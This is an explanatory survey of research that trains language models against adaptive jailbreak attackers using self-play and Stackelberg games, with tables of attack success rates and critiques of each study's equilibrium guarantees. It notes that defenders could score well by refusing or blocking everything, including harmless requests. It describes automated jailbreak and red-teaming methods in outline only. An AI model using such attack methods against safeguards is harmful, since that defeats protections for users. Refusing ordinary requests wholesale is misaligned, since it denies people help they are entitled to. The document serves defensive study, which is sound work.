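Some researchers now train an attacking and a defending language model against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier judges the answer. Some requests are harmless so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

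Liu and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game and prove that the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, unsafe answers score below zero and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. At equilibrium, the attacker can't lower that score by switching to another prompt, so no prompt can produce a negative score.

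The guarantee is modest because "safe" means only safe according to the scoring model, and a model that refused every request would satisfy the same inequality. The game used in training also differs slightly from the one in the proof. The attacker earns a bonus for preserving the intent of the request, but the defender has no matching penalty, so the rewards no longer add up to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

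Their experiments are still useful for comparing an attacker that adapts with one that doesn't. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded against a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The last two versions received the same extra training on ordinary conversation.

| Test set | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained against an adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
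| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

The adapting attacker produced a safer model on three of the four test sets and made no real difference on the fourth. One likely reason is that its attacks were more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender changed too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

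But these test sets are fixed, so they have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues also used three automated attacks that adjust to a model's answers. The strongest succeeded in 76% of attempts against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% after training. For a model half that size, the rate fell from 88% to 80%. At the theorem's equilibrium, the rate would be zero as judged by the scoring model. Nobody had designed the three attacks for this defence, so a tailored attack might well succeed more often.

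Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, disagree with two of these design choices. They use separate models for the two roles because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. When they used a Llama model, they had to make the attacker a version without safety training, because the ordinary version refused to write attacks. They also reject the zero-sum game, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly can win by confusing it into producing gibberish, which teaches the defender little about real attacks.

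Their attacker instead gains when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other, either by complying with a harmful request or by steering away from a harmless one. It gains nothing from gibberish. This is a general-sum game in which the attacker has its own aim, but the researchers chose that aim because it makes training work, without evidence about what real attackers want.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if each model can choose its output for every input independently. Each model is penalised for departing from its original behaviour, so each has a single best choice. Their argument relies on the defender's best answer to a prompt being the same whatever the attacker's strategy. This is reasonable if the prompt shows whether the request is harmful. But if the attacker could turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt,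 the best answer would depend on how often the prompt came from each.

A real language model can't choose each answer independently because all its answers depend on the same parameters, so training only estimates the equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues report a defender that is more helpful and harder to attack than before, with the best results so far on HarmBench. They also say that leading models remain far from robust against attackers who adapt.

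Even an exact Nash equilibrium of this game could leave the defender worse off than its best commitment would. The Nash defender picks the best answer to each prompt separately and ignores how its answers affect which prompts the attacker sends. In the game with two filters, the word filter was the learner's better choice whatever the spammer did, yet the learner gained by committing to the other filter. Similarly, a language model that committed first might give slightly worse answers to some prompts so that attacks are less rewarding.

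### Who leads in a conversation?

*MAGIC* (2026) presents the same kind of training as a sequential game in which the attacker leads. Training alternates between teaching the defender to answer a fixed attacker as safely as possible and teaching the attacker to write prompts that account for the defender's answers. The game assumes that the defender, as the follower, has fully adapted to the attacker, but the attacker trains against the current defender, which is weaker.

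The attacker can be treated as the leader because the prompt comes before the answer within a conversation, even though the developer releases the model before anyone attacks it. If the game is zero-sum and the defender can choose every answer independently, either order gives the same result, because the best policy to commit to is the best answer to each prompt. The order matters when the answers depend on each other. For example, training a model to answer one prompt more safely may make it refuse another that is harmless, and the developer has to settle that trade-off before seeing what attackers will send.

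A successor, *DACE* (2026), explains why such training misses the equilibrium. The equilibrium would again guarantee a safe answer to every prompt, but in training the attacker settles on a few effective tactics and the defender forgets how to handle older ones. Similarly, in the 2004 spam simulation, spammers went back to certain words once the filter no longer treated them as suspicious. *DACE* rewards the attacker for variety and stores earlier attacks for the defender to practise on. These changes are meant to bring training closer to the equilibrium, but they don't compute it.

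*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) makes the defender the leader. In each round of a conversation, the defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. A response that looks safe can therefore be a mistake if it helps the attacker in later rounds. In principle, backward induction solves this game, but there are far too many possible conversations for this to be practical.

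Han and Zhu require only a local condition, that the current prompt fails and the attacker's average success with similar prompts is below a small threshold. Their defence tries to meet this condition by simulating how an attacker might continue and blocking prompts close to any that worked. The table shows the average number of successful jailbreaks per run, using the stronger of two simulated attackers.

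| Model | Rounds | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 33.8 | 27.2 |

The defence halves the number of successful attacks on DeepSeek-V3 over 200 rounds but reduces it by only a fifth on the Llama model. Even in the better case, about one round in five still ends in a jailbreak. The results also vary a good deal between runs, and each figure comes from only five runs.

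The local condition is weaker than a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower uses the best available prompt rather than an average one. If one in a hundred similar prompts always works and the rest always fail, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the working prompt always wins. Han and Zhu's main evidence that their defence meets the local condition is a plot in which the remaining successful prompts are scattered rather than clustered.

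Another problem is that the payoffs give the defender no reason to avoid blocking harmless messages. The defender loses 1 for a jailbreak and gets 0 for anything else, whether it answers the user or blocks the message, so blocking every message is an optimal strategy. Han and Zhu's defence blocked only about 19 prompts per run in the longest test, but they report no test of how many ordinary requests it would refuse. In the 2011 spam game, by contrast, the email provider could give extra weight to errors on legitimate mail.

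None of these systems computes an equilibrium for the language models it trains or protects. The experiments measure what training or simulation achieves without the ideal players that the theorems describe. They are useful mainly as evidence that a defender learns more from an attacker that keeps changing, which is a good argument for adaptive training whether or not it is described as a game.

Researchers are still applying Stackelberg models to AI security, for example in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026). In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose applying the games used to plan airport patrols to AI safety, which avoids modelling every possible prompt. The defender in these games can inspect only some of what happens. If there are few places to inspect, existing methods can compute the defender's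 best commitment, as they did for the airport.
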